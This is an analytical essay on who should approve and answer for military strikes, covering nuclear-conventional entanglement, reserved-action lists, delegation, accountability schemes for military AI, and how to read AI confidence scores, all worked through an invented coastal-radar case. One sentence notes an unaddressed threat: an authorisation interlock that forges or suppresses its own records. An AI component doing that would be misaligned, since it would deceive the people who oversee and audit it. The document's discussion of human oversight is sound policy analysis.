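Entanglement refers to links between conventional and nuclear forces that make it hard to fight one without affecting the other. *Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) observed that conventional weapons can increasingly threaten command and warning systems that serve both kinds of forces, including some systems in space or far from any likely battlefield. *For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019) used the term "incidental attack" for a conventional strike on such a system by a state that only wants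 to win the conventional fight. The radar strike would be an incidental attack if the radar's owner has nuclear weapons.

Entanglement also takes other forms. Acton and colleagues cite China's DF-26 missile, which reportedly takes either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so an attacker aiming at conventional missiles might destroy nuclear ones. Similarly, a navy hunting attack submarines may appear to be hunting the submarines that carry nuclear missiles, because the other side can't tell which kind it is after.

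A state whose warning system comes under attack may conclude that a nuclear strike is about to follow, which Acton and colleagues call misinterpreted warning. Even if it does not yet expect a strike, it may feel that it has to act. American nuclear strategy includes plans to limit the damage of a nuclear war by destroying enemy nuclear weapons, which requires working satellites and sensors. If the United States thought it was about to lose them, it might act while it still could. In 2018 it threatened that it might use nuclear weapons in response to attacks on these systems.

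Entangled targets are the hardest to spot, partly for administrative reasons. Under American guidance from the 2010s, staff gave the intelligence agencies one description and one primary function for each proposed target, to keep vetting quick. Listing other functions was useful but not required for vetting, so an entry for the radar could have said only "tracks ships" and still been accurate. Searching NATO's "dual-use" category wouldn't have helped an officer find the radar either, because the category covers targets with both military and civilian uses. A Pentagon manual described in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) does acknowledge that careless work on targets can have "negative strategic repercussions".

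A target can also become entangled without changing. Early-warning satellites would probably be the best existing way to detect the launch of long-range gliding missiles. Acton argues that if the United States deploys conventional missiles of this type, Russian warning satellites will almost inevitably gain a role in conventional war, giving American commanders a reason to attack them. So someone has to review the list whenever either side fields an important new weapon. Acton proposes making one senior official, such as the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, responsible for managing the risk of inadvertent escalation across all military activities. That official would be a natural choice to take charge of the list.

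The closest real parallel to the radar case came in May 2024, when Ukraine severely damaged a large radar at Armavir, in southern Russia. It apparently also attacked one at Orsk but failed. Both radars belonged to the system that would warn Moscow of an American nuclear attack. The War Zone's *Strike On Russian Strategic Early Warning Radar Site Is A Big Deal* described the Armavir strike as seemingly the first of its kind. Ukraine may have had an ordinary military motive, since the Armavir radar could probably detect some of the American-supplied ballistic missiles it was firing towards Crimea. But the radar covered only a small part of the war zone, and the missiles had already been getting through. The Orsk radar was too far away to affect the fighting.

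Acton worried more about what Russia would expect next than about the damage. Russia had some spare capacity, so its warning system probably still worked about as well as before. But Russia had no reason to think Ukraine would stop at two radars, and it might suspect that the United States had ordered the strikes. Acton thought Russia was unlikely to respond with nuclear weapons, and it did not.

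Iran went further in 2026. Its strikes on American bases in the Middle East first focused on aircraft hangars and systems that detect incoming attacks, according to an Associated Press analysis, *Iran targeted US air defenses then hit aircraft and buildings* (ABC News, 2026). An analyst quoted in *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower* (Scanlon, 2026) described the pattern as close to deliberate doctrine. Again, no nuclear response followed.

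So an attack on warning systems doesn't reliably lead to nuclear war. But Iran has no nuclear weapons, so Washington had no reason to read the strikes as the start of a nuclear attack. Neither war pitted two nuclear powers against each other directly, which is the situation Acton fears most. Most experts in Russia and China don't consider inadvertent escalation a serious risk even in that situation. This worries Acton and colleagues, because leaders who don't believe in accidental escalation are more likely to assume that an ambiguous attack was deliberate.

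### How armed forces already reserve decisions

Rules of engagement are the most familiar way to reserve a decision for a senior commander. They can forbid a weapon, a target or an area unless that commander agrees. Changes to the rules can also be reserved. For example, the standing American rules, which are partly secret (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2005), cover air and sea missions to defend the United States itself unless the Secretary of Defense directs otherwise.

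American forces also have a category of "sensitive targets", which the president or the Secretary of Defense must review and approve. Regional commanders normally set the criteria in their plans and rules of engagement. A target usually qualifies because striking it carries a high risk of harming civilians or the environment, angering the public, or causing political or diplomatic trouble, for instance because it is near a neighbouring state. The radar could qualify because of the diplomatic risk, but only if someone recognises that risk.

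A target can be both sensitive and "time-sensitive", so senior people have to approve the strike but there's hardly any time to ask them. American planners are supposed to anticipate such targets and prepare for them in advance. They also keep a restricted list of valid targets, and the radar would be a good candidate for it. Forces may attack targets on the list only within stated limits, such as never by day or only with a certain weapon, and anyone who wants to exceed those limits has to ask the headquarters that set them.

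By default, NATO delegates control over targeting "as low as is reasonably possible". The authority comes from the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's political body. Cyber targets may need higher-level approval than others.

Senior approval can come before the moment of firing. A slide published in The Intercept's *The Kill Chain* indicates that, for drone strikes in places such as Somalia, President Obama approved each target but not each strike. Proposals went through the Joint Chiefs, the Secretary of Defense and committees of senior advisers, and after that someone else could choose when to strike. The weakness is that an approval can become outdated while the aircraft wait for a clear view.

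### Cyber operations, from PPD-20 to NSPM-13

American cyber policy has tried both reserving decisions for the president and delegating them. Under Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20), which Obama signed in 2012, the president had to approve cyber operations likely to have "significant consequences". These included deaths, serious damage to property and significant retaliation against the United States, the last of which is close to a direct test for escalation. According to the Washington Free Beacon's *Cyber War Details Revealed*, though, the Secretary of Defense could authorise emergency cyber actions without first asking the president, and commanders could use cyber attacks within a military action that the president had already approved.

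Critics thought consulting other agencies delayed operations needlessly. Defenders valued the process as a way to think through the repercussions of an attack, according to WorkScoop's *PPD-20 successor has yielded ‘operational success,’ Federal CISO says*. In The Cipher Brief's *Memo to POTUS*, one adviser recommended loosening the rules only with conditions, because otherwise the Pentagon "might just drag you into more unwanted fights".

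President Trump replaced PPD-20 in August 2018 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13). This ended the requirement for presidential approval of cyber operations outside American networks, according to the Potomac Officers Club's *Biden Administration Reviewing Trump-Era Cyber Memorandum*. The Secretary of Defense could then receive "well-defined authorities" for urgent operations. Lawfare's *President Biden’s Policy Changes for Offensive Cyber Operations* explains that whoever held such an authority could make decisions that would otherwise have gone to the National Security Council. In effect, senior officials set the limits for a group of operations and let others decide on the individual operations within them. That can work well if the limits are set with escalation in mind.

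Outsiders can't easily tell whether anyone did. Congress waited more than 17 months to see NSPM-13, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Receives Long-Awaited Memorandum from White House on Cyber Policy*. After reading it, Representative Jim Langevin said he was more confident that the necessary checks existed. CyberScoop's *Biden set to approve expansive authorities for Pentagon to carry out cyber operations* reports that the Biden administration reviewed the policy and planned to keep most of the delegation, while letting other agencies flag worrying operations through a "documented dispute resolution process". This looks like a decent compromise, because the State Department doesn't have to clear every operation but its objections are recorded.

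The August 2026 programme for private companies is stricter than NSPM-13. Every package of operations needs written approval from the programme's executive directors, according to Crowell & Moring's *License to Hack*.

### Small actions that add up

Some actions look harmless one at a time. Suppose six commanders along a border are each allowed to send two small drones a day across it to look at air defences. Two flights a day hardly seem to need a superior's approval, but the other side could face 84 a week from the six commanders combined.

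If each flight had a 1% chance of provoking a serious response, independently of the others, the chance of at least one in a week would be about 57%. The real figure could be lower, since air-defence crews get used to routine flights. It could also be much higher, because the other government may see the flights as a single campaign. In September 2025 about twenty Russian drones entered Polish airspace in one night, and Poland called for consultations with its NATO allies. Stray drones had crossed the border before and drawn much less reaction.

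Published doctrine gives only a rough idea of where the limit is. Russia's conditions for possible nuclear use include reliable information about a "massive" launch of aircraft, missiles and drones that cross its border. The Russia Maritime Studies Institute translation gives no number for "massive", and Russia may well not have set one.

The list of reserved actions needs an entry for the total number of flights, because no single flight belongs on the list. For example, after ten crossings in a week, the next might need approval from the regional headquarters. The person who watches the total has to be senior enough to see every unit's flights and order all of them to stop, which none of the six commanders can do. That person should count what the other side would count, which probably includes allied flights, cyber intrusions and naval patrols as well as drones.

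### How many decisions can one person make?

A list of actions that need a named person's approval is useful only if that person gives each one enough attention. At 1,000 targets in 24 hours, a pace that American forces exceeded in the 2026 war with Iran, a new target comes up every 86 seconds. The more of these decisions the list reserves for approval, the less time one officer on duty has for each.

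| Share reserved | Decisions in 24 hours | Average time for each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | about 29 minutes |
| 50% | 500 | under 3 minutes |
| All | 1,000 | 86 seconds |

An officer with 29 minutes can read the file, call an analyst and ask what else a radar does, but an officer with under 3 minutes can do little more than check that the form is complete.

The 5% figure makes the situation look slightly better than it is, because requests don't arrive evenly. If they come at random and each takes 20 minutes to decide, a request will wait about 23 minutes on average before the officer starts on it. Adding a second officer is an inexpensive way to cut the average wait to under two minutes, as long as each request still goes to just one of them.

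Many officers and politicians object that reserving decisions takes time, and that delay loses fights. Targets move, and an enemy who knows his opponent has to ask permission can act first. Representative Mike Gallagher made a similar argument in WisPolitics' *U.S. Rep. Gallagher* (2022), when he urged Biden to leave NSPM-13 unchanged. He said it gave the Pentagon speed and agility, and that fast offensive cyber operations were an essential deterrent to countries such as Russia.

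The objection that approval takes too long is strong if the list of actions requiring it is long, but much weaker if the list is short. If 5% of decisions need approval, the other 95% go as fast as before. Many of that 5% don't need to be slow either, because someone can make them in advance. A radar big enough to watch for missiles usually stays in one place for years, so nobody should be deciding in 90 seconds whether to destroy it.

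This reply doesn't cover every case. A mobile missile launcher may appear unexpectedly and be gone before a minister answers the phone. A force that reserves such targets for a minister's approval will miss some chances to strike, and will sometimes lose ships or people. It should admit this when it draws up the list of actions that need approval.

A list can also give an enemy a reason to put more of its conventional forces near nuclear weapons, if it learns that its opponent won't quickly strike anything near them. Acton and colleagues suggest that China may not want to separate its nuclear and conventional forces, partly because keeping them together helps deter American attacks on the conventional ones. Keeping the list secret reduces this incentive a little, as does reserving only specific sites rather than everything within some distance of them.

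NATO's targeting procedures explicitly leave self-defence unrestricted, and a captain should not have to ask a minister before shooting down an incoming missile. But an operator might argue that a radar tracking friendly ships is already part of an attack, and that striking it therefore needs no one's permission. The rules of engagement should settle beforehand whether being tracked is enough to justify a strike in self-defence.

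### Classifying the radar case

A comparison with two real strikes shows how much the answers can differ for targets that are all called "radar". On 5 June 2026, during a ceasefire, American forces shot down four Iranian attack drones and then struck coastal surveillance radars at Goruk and on Qeshm Island (AFP, *US strikes radar installations in Iran*, 2026).

| Test | Radar case | Armavir, 2024 | Goruk and Qeshm, 2026 |
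|---|---|---|---|
| What is it? | A ship-tracking radar that also feeds missile warning | A nuclear early-warning radar with a small role in the war | Coastal surveillance radars |
| Where is it? | On the coast of a state not yet at war | In Russia, during a war | In Iran, during a ceasefire |
| Whose is it? | The other state's | A nuclear power's | A state's without nuclear weapons |
| Can anyone undo the effect? | Not quickly | Not quickly | Not quickly |
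| How could the owner misread it? | As the start of a missile attack | As American preparation for nuclear war | As the end of the ceasefire |

The strike on the Iranian radars probably belonged on a list too, because it put a ceasefire at risk. But the danger there was that the strike would be misread as a return to a war both sides already knew. The strike in the invented case could start a new war, so a political leader, such as the defence minister, should decide on it rather than the admiral.

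The existing rule is better than nothing, but the admiral doesn't know about the missile-warning link. A good entry would name the site and cover any action that blinds or damages the radar, whether with a missile, a jammer or a computer virus. The minister would decide whether to approve an attack before the aircraft took off. Without approval by then, the software wouldn't give the operator the option to attack, and the ships would have to rely on their own defences or move.

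### Signs of a bad list

If commanders often ask for exceptions and always get them, the category of actions that need approval is probably too broad. An approver who grants 98 of 100 requests either has subordinates with very good judgment or isn't reading the requests carefully. A sudden rise in strikes that units report as self-defence or emergencies suggests that they are using those labels to avoid asking for approval.

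Queues of approval requests are easier to measure. If requests regularly expire before anyone answers them, the force has in effect banned those actions without anyone deciding to. Adding approvers helps for a while, but it is usually better to remove an action from the list of those that need approval.

Categories that no one has ever invoked are harder to interpret. An entry for attacks on nuclear forces should go unused for decades, so its disuse may be a good sign. But an entry for "warning sensors" might go unused because the target database labels them all as ship-tracking radars. Exercise organizers can test for this by including a mislabeled warning radar among a few hundred ordinary targets and checking whether anyone refers it for approval.

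## Assigning the person and delegating authority

A list of reserved actions can name the defence minister as the person who should decide about the radar, but that alone doesn't make her answerable. She may never have seen the list, or the request may reach her office at three in the morning with a minute left to decide. An assignment makes a person answerable only if they have the authority to decide, the necessary information, enough time, a way to stop the action, and notice that they will have to answer for it.

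### Five good excuses

One way to test an assignment is to imagine the inquiry after a disastrous strike and ask which good excuses the accountable person could truthfully give. Examples are "I wasn't allowed to refuse", "nobody told me what the radar did", "I had seven seconds", "I couldn't call it back" and "I didn't know it was my job". Whoever makes the assignment has to ensure beforehand that none of these will be true.

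Authority has to include the right to refuse. Suppose the squadron orders its operator to accept every recommendation the software rates above 90%. The operator's tap is then a formality, and whoever wrote the 90% rule made the decision. In *Meaningful Human Command*, the philosopher Devitt (2023) uses the term "cooked apple" for a capable soldier in this sort of position, who is neither wicked nor unwell but has lost any real control over events because the system left them so small a part. Devitt argues that such people aren't responsible for what follows, though they are often the easiest to blame.

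The legal scholar West (2024), in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, asks whether the commander reasonably understood how the weapon works. In the radar case, that understanding is necessary but not sufficient, because an admiral may know the aircraft thoroughly and know nothing of the radar's link to missile warning. Devitt borrows a stricter standard from medicine, where a patient's consent may be invalid if doctors gave misleading or incomplete information. But ignorance shouldn't become an easy excuse. An officer who has an analyst on the line and doesn't ask is much more to blame than one with nobody to ask. The assignment should therefore include a duty to ask and the name of someone who can answer.

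Ninety seconds is little time for one recommendation, and if all twelve aircraft send one at once, the operator has only 7.5 seconds for each. Practice helps with quick, rule-of-thumb judgements, but Devitt argues that training cannot speed up slow, deliberate reasoning. Working out how a foreign government will interpret a strike requires this slower reasoning, so someone has to do it before the aircraft take off.

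A means of stopping an action is useless if the order to stop arrives too late. Suppose the missile has to fly 60 kilometres at 250 metres a second, which takes four minutes. If a message to the flagship and back also takes four minutes, the admiral hears of the launch when the missile is halfway there, and even an instant order to abort arrives just as the missile does. West cites the legal scholar Peter Margulies, who thinks that a unit using autonomous weapons should be able to monitor them continuously and override them or shut them down at any time. By that standard, the admiral is the wrong person to rely on to stop the missile after launch.

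An officer who is told in advance that she will have to answer for a strike has a reason to check the database, test the radio link and turn down the post if something is missing. But Devitt warns that people overseeing machines too fast to follow may avoid intervening, even when things are going badly, because they fear the blame. The notice should therefore state that they will also have to answer for failing to act.

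### Two schemes that name officers

Australia and Britain have gone further than most countries in making specific people responsible for military AI. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) require an "identifiable" official, the Accountable Officer, to be specifically accountable for the actions, outcomes and decisions of AI-enabled functions. The officer changes as a system moves through its life, for example from purchase into service, and officials must document each transfer. The outgoing officer must first explain the system's risks, limitations and controls to the next one. Everyone also stays accountable for their earlier contributions, so a designer who changes jobs is still accountable for the design.

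Accountable Officers may delegate authority and responsibility down the chain of command, but they must document the delegation, and they remain just as accountable themselves. They also have to choose how humans will control the system and make sure its users have the right training.

The weakness is that these officers are likely to be far removed from operations. The policy's examples are capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities, who fund, buy and design equipment and would not normally know that an aircraft was approaching a foreign radar. The definition is broad enough to include an operational commander once the aircraft are in service, but the examples include no such post. "Identifiable" is also weaker than "identified", because an inquiry could work out the right official from an organisation chart months later, and that official might not have known they were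 responsible.

The policy also leaves out the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cyber agency, which has its own framework for ethical AI. A cyber attack on the radar could therefore come under different rules from a missile strike.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) requires each of the ministry's main organisations to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who makes sure that its AI projects have proper ethical assurance. All the major organisations have now done so, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. Each organisation's board must also send a yearly statement, backed by auditable evidence, to the Second Permanent Under-Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior officials. Projects with the gravest ethical risks need approval from the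 same official or, exceptionally, from ministers, while moderate and minor risks stay within the organisation. When a system moves from development into operational use, the receiving organisation's senior officer must "understand and accept the risk" of using it.

These senior officers oversee whole portfolios of projects, so they are as far removed from a decision to attack the radar as their Australian counterparts. A less prominent rule in JSP 936 applies more directly. It requires a statement, for every agreed context of use, of where humans are involved and who is ultimately accountable for the system's use. If the context changes, officials must review both. They would have to do so, for example, before anyone sent aircraft approved for protecting ships at sea to attack a radar on the mainland.

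That rule still assigns a person to a type of use rather than to an individual strike, but it would at least force someone to discuss mainland targets in advance. It is hard to tell how far British units have put it into practice. The cover note describes the directive as in many ways an "aiming point", because many of the supporting tools were unfinished.

### Passing authority down

No minister can decide everything, so most decisions depend on delegation. Nobody can pass on authority they don't have, and each step should normally pass on less than the one before. For example, the minister might let the admiral approve strikes on mobile launchers that have fired at the ships. The admiral might let the squadron commander approve these strikes only within 30 kilometres of the coast, and the squadron commander might let the operator approve them only where no building stands within 500 metres.

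Limits on numbers need more care when authority is delegated, because strikes by different commanders add up. If an admiral who may approve two strikes a day permits each of three squadron commanders to carry out two, the admiral has in effect allowed six. The admiral has to divide the limit among the commanders or keep a running total of their strikes.

A delegation should expire at a set time or when a stated event happens, such as the opening of talks, whichever comes first. Renewing it takes only a phone call, which is worth the effort because it makes the minister reconsider the delegation. She should also be able to withdraw it early, but should treat it as still in force until the person holding it acknowledges the withdrawal.

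People who receive authority shouldn't pass it on without permission. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) traces this to an old common-law rule that an agent needs the principal's express or implied consent to delegate, except for acts that require no judgement. The rule protects the principal's choice of whose judgement to trust. The admiral may have picked a squadron commander because she spent ten years studying air defences. If she goes to bed and leaves the decision to the duty lieutenant, the admiral is relying on someone he never chose. The same rule matters for software agents that can create other agents.

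Each delegation also needs to be recorded before anyone acts on it. Blycha and colleagues are wary of approvals given in workplace chat programs, now a common way to expand an AI agent's permissions. The message is stored separately from the system whose permissions it changed, and people can edit or delete it later.

The Australian principle that delegating doesn't reduce accountability is more workable if it splits the duties. The person who received the authority answers for the decision, and the person who gave it answers for choosing that person, setting the limits and supervising. Read loosely, the principle could make one officer accountable for thousands of other people's decisions. If the operator strikes a launcher 400 metres from a school, the operator has broken the 500-metre limit, but most of the blame is the squadron commander's if she never mentioned that limit.

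### Shift changes, lost links and allies' software

Suppose an officer launches four aircraft at 05:50, the watch changes at 06:00, and the aircraft will reach the coast at 06:20. It seems fair that the outgoing officer answers for launching them, and that the incoming officer answers for letting them continue, but only after learning what the aircraft are doing and gaining the ability to recall them. Until then, the outgoing officer should stay in charge, even if tired.

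Devitt describes a similar rule that Australia has considered for self-driving cars, under which the software company is liable for errors while the car drives itself and the human is liable after taking over. Such a rule is hard to apply in the first minute or so after a handover. An officer who takes over twelve aircraft at 06:00 and receives a recommendation at 06:01 is formally in charge but barely in control. Briefly pausing new strikes around each handover would help, but it would create a predictable gap that an enemy might notice.

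People can lose contact with their superiors, so the list should name a deputy for the admiral to contact if the minister is unreachable. If nobody answers, the admiral should not take the reserved action. Some nuclear powers have at times relaxed that rule because they feared losing their leaders in a first strike.

A weapon can also lose contact with its operator. If its authority to attack ends at once, an enemy with a cheap jammer can stop the whole force from attacking. If that authority continues for the rest of the mission, nobody can call the weapon off when a ceasefire begins. A fixed grace period, with limits on area and targets, is a reasonable compromise. A named person should decide how long it lasts, because ten minutes and two hours carry very different risks.

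In a coalition, a British officer might receive a recommendation from American software built to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", while British policy requires meaningful human control. Even if the software is excellent, the officer may not be allowed to see its test results. Each state is responsible for its own forces, so an ally's approval of the software is useful evidence but not sufficient.

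JSP 936 requires the ministry to identify how the military setting differs from the one that the designers of a civilian robotic or autonomous system had in mind, and to test for the difference. The same rule would suit allies' software. If the ally won't share enough information for this, the officer can treat the tool's output as a tip that needs checking, but cannot sensibly answer for a strike that depends on it.

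### One signature or several?

When a strike requires two people's approval, the second person should have a different source of information from the first. Suppose each has a 10% chance of overlooking that the target radar is linked to missile warning. If they check independently, the chance that both miss it is 1%. If both rely on the same database entry, which reads "tracks ships", the chance is still 10%. Blycha and colleagues make the same point about safeguards in general, arguing that layers multiply protection only if they don't fail together.

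Joint approval also gives each person an excuse, since each can assume that the other checked. Devitt asks whether a planning team should share responsibility for an autonomous fleet, but favours tying acts of war to specific people, because such acts are political and other states need to be able to judge them.

The two ideas are compatible if several people can block an action but only one can authorize it. The intelligence officer could block the strike if the radar's functions are unclear, and the legal adviser could block it if it would be unlawful. Each would answer for their own advice, and the minister alone would answer for the decision to attack. This differs from the two-person rule for nuclear weapons, which mainly guards against one person acting alone.

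### Authorising actions in advance

Devitt proposes what she calls an "advance control directive" for weapons that act too fast, or too slowly, for people to follow. The model is the advance care directive, in which patients set out which treatments they would accept once they can no longer decide for themselves. Preparing the military version would go roughly like this:

1. Staff gather what they know about their own forces, the enemy, and the likely weather and terrain.
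2. Specialists build a simulated battlefield that includes the autonomous weapons.
3. The commander runs scenarios with lawyers, technologists, decision scientists, and simulation and operational experts. They slow down events that would take milliseconds and speed up those that would take weeks.
4. They decide which actions the weapons may take and which conditions trigger each one.
5. They write the orders, check in simulation that the weapons carry them out as intended, and adjust them.
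6. The commander signs the directive.

Once deployed, the weapons compare what they sense with the scenarios, act within the limits and transmit their records when contact returns. The directive would also distinguish the functions the manufacturer designed from the behaviour the commander authorised. The person who signs the directive needs to know the weapon intimately. More senior commanders need a good summary, and Devitt suggests that they should accept ultimate responsibility for deploying the weapon.

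In the radar case, this could allow several weeks of thought instead of 90 seconds. A directive might let the aircraft attack mobile launchers but forbid attacks on any fixed radar. But nobody on Devitt's list of participants has the job of studying the other government, so the team could rehearse the strike repeatedly without considering how that government would interpret it.

Devitt acknowledges extensive evidence that advance care directives in medicine often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change quickly and conversations rarely go deep enough. She replies that commanders can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that a machine won't change its mind. This gives some reassurance about the machine, but it doesn't help if the situation changes, because a weapon that faithfully follows an outdated directive may be the problem.

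Blycha and colleagues propose the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, software that checks each act against a person's written authority before it happens. The design is meant mostly for companies and governments, but they also apply it to defence. A force would register each autonomous system, tied to a particular version of its software, with the defence department as the legally responsible body. A digital mandate would name the Accountable Officer and set the limits of the system's authority. Planners would write the mission plan in the usual format and pair its paragraphs with rules that a computer can test, such as the permitted area, hours and targets. The approving officer would then sign the plan cryptographically.

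Further down the chain, each delegation would produce a credential, a digital proof of authority no broader than that of the credential above it. Before the aircraft acted, a component called the legal interlock would check the credential and the rules. It could allow the action, deny it, send it to a named officer, or refer it to a central system if it lacked the information to decide. For some kinds of strike, it could require separate approvals from a commander and a legal officer. Allied forces could load each other's national restrictions into their systems.

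If the radar were on the list of reserved actions, the interlock would block the strike and send the request to the minister. The aircraft would carry the rules on board, so the block would work without a radio link. Their authority would end at the limits set in the plan, and a recall order would stop them as soon as it arrived.

This design has little evidence to support it so far. Blycha and colleagues' worked example is an imaginary search-and-rescue drone, and they leave lethal autonomous weapons for a later paper. They have yet to provide a formal proof that authority can never grow as it passes down the chain, or a full account of threats such as an interlock that forges or suppresses its own records. A simulation is under way to compare the harm that AI agents cause with and without the architecture.

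Neither proposal deals with what the people drafting the rules forget to include. Blycha and colleagues accept that the interlock doesn't constrain anything the clauses omit. If nobody has put the radar on the list, every credential will be valid and the aircraft may still start a war. They also accept that the architecture can't ensure that a person thinks carefully about a request. It could record that the minister approved forty requests in an hour, but not whether she read them. No directive or credential can make a government discipline someone it would rather protect.

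### Advisers, testers, buyers and suppliers

Many people besides the commander affect whether a strike goes wrong. JSP 936 says the operator is not solely responsible for an AI system's behaviour, and it requires named people to be responsible for contributing factors such as the correctness of training data. West argues that if the commander took appropriate care, an investigation can then consider whether a manufacturer, tester, programmer, maintainer or operator acted negligently, recklessly or intentionally.

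The operator is responsible for following the rules of engagement, rejecting recommendations that look wrong and stopping a strike when the facts change. Operators shouldn't be held responsible for a foreign government's reaction unless someone has given them the information and the time to consider it. The legal adviser is responsible for the quality of the advice and for saying so if there was too little time to give any. Commanders sometimes mistake advice that a strike is lawful for advice that it is wise.

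Testers are responsible for whether their trials resembled the conditions of use and for reporting what they found. A test on a desert range doesn't establish how the software will behave among lighthouses and fishing boats. Buyers are responsible for accepting the known limits and telling others about them. West, following the legal scholar Afonso Seixas-Nunes, distinguishes an unforeseeable hardware malfunction from an unforeseeable software error. Neither makes anyone criminally liable, but the state may still owe reparations for a software error, because it chose to use a system that might behave unpredictably. A buyer would therefore find it hard to claim that software errors were a complete surprise.

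Suppliers are harder to place in the chain of responsibility. In early 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, refused to let the Pentagon use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. It argued, among other things, that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon insisted on the right to use them for any lawful purpose and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a label Anthropic challenged in court.

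The Pentagon was reasonably concerned that a company able to switch off a weapon mid-mission would have power over the strike without being in the chain of command or answering to voters. NSPM-11 later ruled out that power. But a company that refuses a use before signing a contract is not taking part in any strike, and it may know better than its customer how its product fails. The supplier's duty is to be honest about those failures and to fix them. In Britain, according to the law firm Burges Salmon, guidance linked to JSP 936 indicates to suppliers how the Ministry of Defence expects them to design AI and provide evidence for it. None of this makes the supplier accountable for choosing the radar.

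### What the Autonomous Warfare Command changes

Defense Secretary Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it is to have "service-like authorities". In the American system, the services, such as the Army and Navy, mostly recruit, train and equip forces. Orders to fight normally run from the president through the Secretary of Defense to the commander responsible for a region or mission. The phrase therefore suggests that the new command will have power over buying drones and training people to use them, and nothing in the announcement gives it the power to approve strikes. The Pentagon still needs Congress to pass legislation establishing the command, and that legislation could change its powers.

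The command may still affect who can answer for a strike. Hegseth wants to combine buying with operations, link troops directly with entrepreneurs, and move decisions and money closer to frontline units. A unit that gets new targeting software every week may fight better, and the war in Ukraine is a strong argument for adapting quickly. But the officer who accepted last week's version may not understand this week's. If the new command's engineers change the software and a regional commander orders the strike, each may think the other checked how it ranks radars. The simplest remedy is for a system's acceptance to lapse whenever an update changes how it selects targets, until a named officer accepts the new version.

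### The radar case, filled in

The names below are invented, like the case. Each person would sign their row before the aircraft took off.

| Decision or duty | Who answers | Limits and expiry | How they can stop it | If out of contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking the radar by missile, jamming or cyber attack | Anna Hale, defence minister | This site only; 24 hours, or until talks open; no delegation | Withdraw approval before launch | Her named deputy decides; if neither answers, no attack |
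| Recording everything the radar does | Major Lind, intelligence officer | All fixed radars on this coast; weekly review | Block the site as a target | Unreviewed sites stay blocked |
| Advising whether the attack is lawful | Lieutenant Commander Marsh, legal adviser | Advice on this attack; new advice if the facts change | Object, which sends the decision back to Hale | Relief adviser on the flagship |
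| Setting the patrol area and counting all strikes | Rear Admiral Brandt | Two strikes a day in total; no mainland targets without Hale | Order all aircraft home | Existing limits stay; no new permissions |
| Launching and recalling the aircraft | Commander Osei, squadron commander | 06:00 to 18:00, then a signed handover | Recall all twelve aircraft | Aircraft turn back after ten minutes without a link |
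| Accepting or rejecting each recommendation | Lieutenant Novak, operator | Approved targets only, one at a time | Reject it, or abort the missile in flight | No new attacks |
| Accepting the software and its known faults | Dr Kaur, capability manager | This version only; ends with any update to targeting | Ground the aircraft | Last accepted version stays in use |

If Hale approves the attack, Novak is the only person who can stop the missile during its four-minute flight. He therefore needs standing permission to abort without asking anyone, and a promise that nobody will punish him if he aborts in good faith and it turns out to be unnecessary.

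## Authorising an action on a machine's recommendation

Suppose that Anna Hale, the defence minister in the radar case, has approved an attack on the radar, and that the aircraft find it at 09:14. The software recommends a strike, and Lieutenant Novak, the operator, has 90 seconds to accept or reject it. That is too little time to work out how a foreign government will react, but it may be enough to check whether anything has changed since Hale considered the question. A good approval procedure therefore has Hale judge the likely reaction beforehand and Novak check for changes before deciding.

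The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, published a scenario in 2026 in which a commander must decide whether to act on a machine's recommendation. At 02:47, software supplied by a partner country recommends a strike with a confidence score of 0.94. Intelligence staff whom the commander has never met have spent sixteen hours studying the target. The commander has 90 seconds to decide, including 30 for the legal officer. With no standard procedure to follow, the commander invents one, asks whether the team is working to the partner's standard or Australia's, and authorises the strike. The strike goes well, but only by luck, since the next commander may invent a worse procedure.

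### What a confidence score means

A score of 0.94 may not mean a 94% chance that the target is real, because that chance depends partly on what share of the objects the software examines are real targets. Suppose that 20% of 1,000 candidates are real, and that the software is right 94% of the time about both the real and the false ones. It would then identify 188 real targets correctly and mistake 48 false ones for real, so about 80% of the objects it identified as targets would be real.

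| | Real targets | False targets |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 200 | 800 |
| Marked as targets by the software | 188 | 48 |

The software marks 236 candidates as targets, and 188 of them, or about 80%, are real. If only 5% of all the candidates it examines are real targets, the share of marked candidates that are real drops to 45%, although the software is as good as before. Real targets could easily become this rare during a long campaign, because forces tend to hit the obvious ones first.

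A confidence score may be a calibrated probability rather than an accuracy figure, which means that 94% of recommendations scored 0.94 turn out to be right. But engineers calibrate the score on test data. If half of the candidates in the tests were real and only 20% are real in the field, only about 80% of recommendations scored 0.94 will be right. The approver therefore needs to know what kind of number the score is and how closely the tests resembled today's conditions.

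A second source or a second signature adds little if it relies on the same information as the first. If two systems are each right 94% of the time and their errors are independent, about 98% of the targets that both mark are real.

Sources that agree can also mislead people. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls leading an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised the team to fire, but they fired at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. He thinks software that flags contradictions might have helped him, though he opposes letting machines make lethal decisions in close combat.

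None of these figures measures how the other side will react. The object on the coast is a radar and it is tracking the ships, but even if the software assigned 99.9% confidence to both facts, the strike would be no less likely to start a war.

### What the approver should see and check

Novak's screen should show him the facts that could change his mind:

- everything the radar is known to do, including its link to missile warning;
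- who approved the attack, within what limits and until when;
- the confidence score and what it measures;
- which sensors the information came from and how old it is;
- the software version, and whether a named officer has accepted it;
- what will happen if he does not answer.

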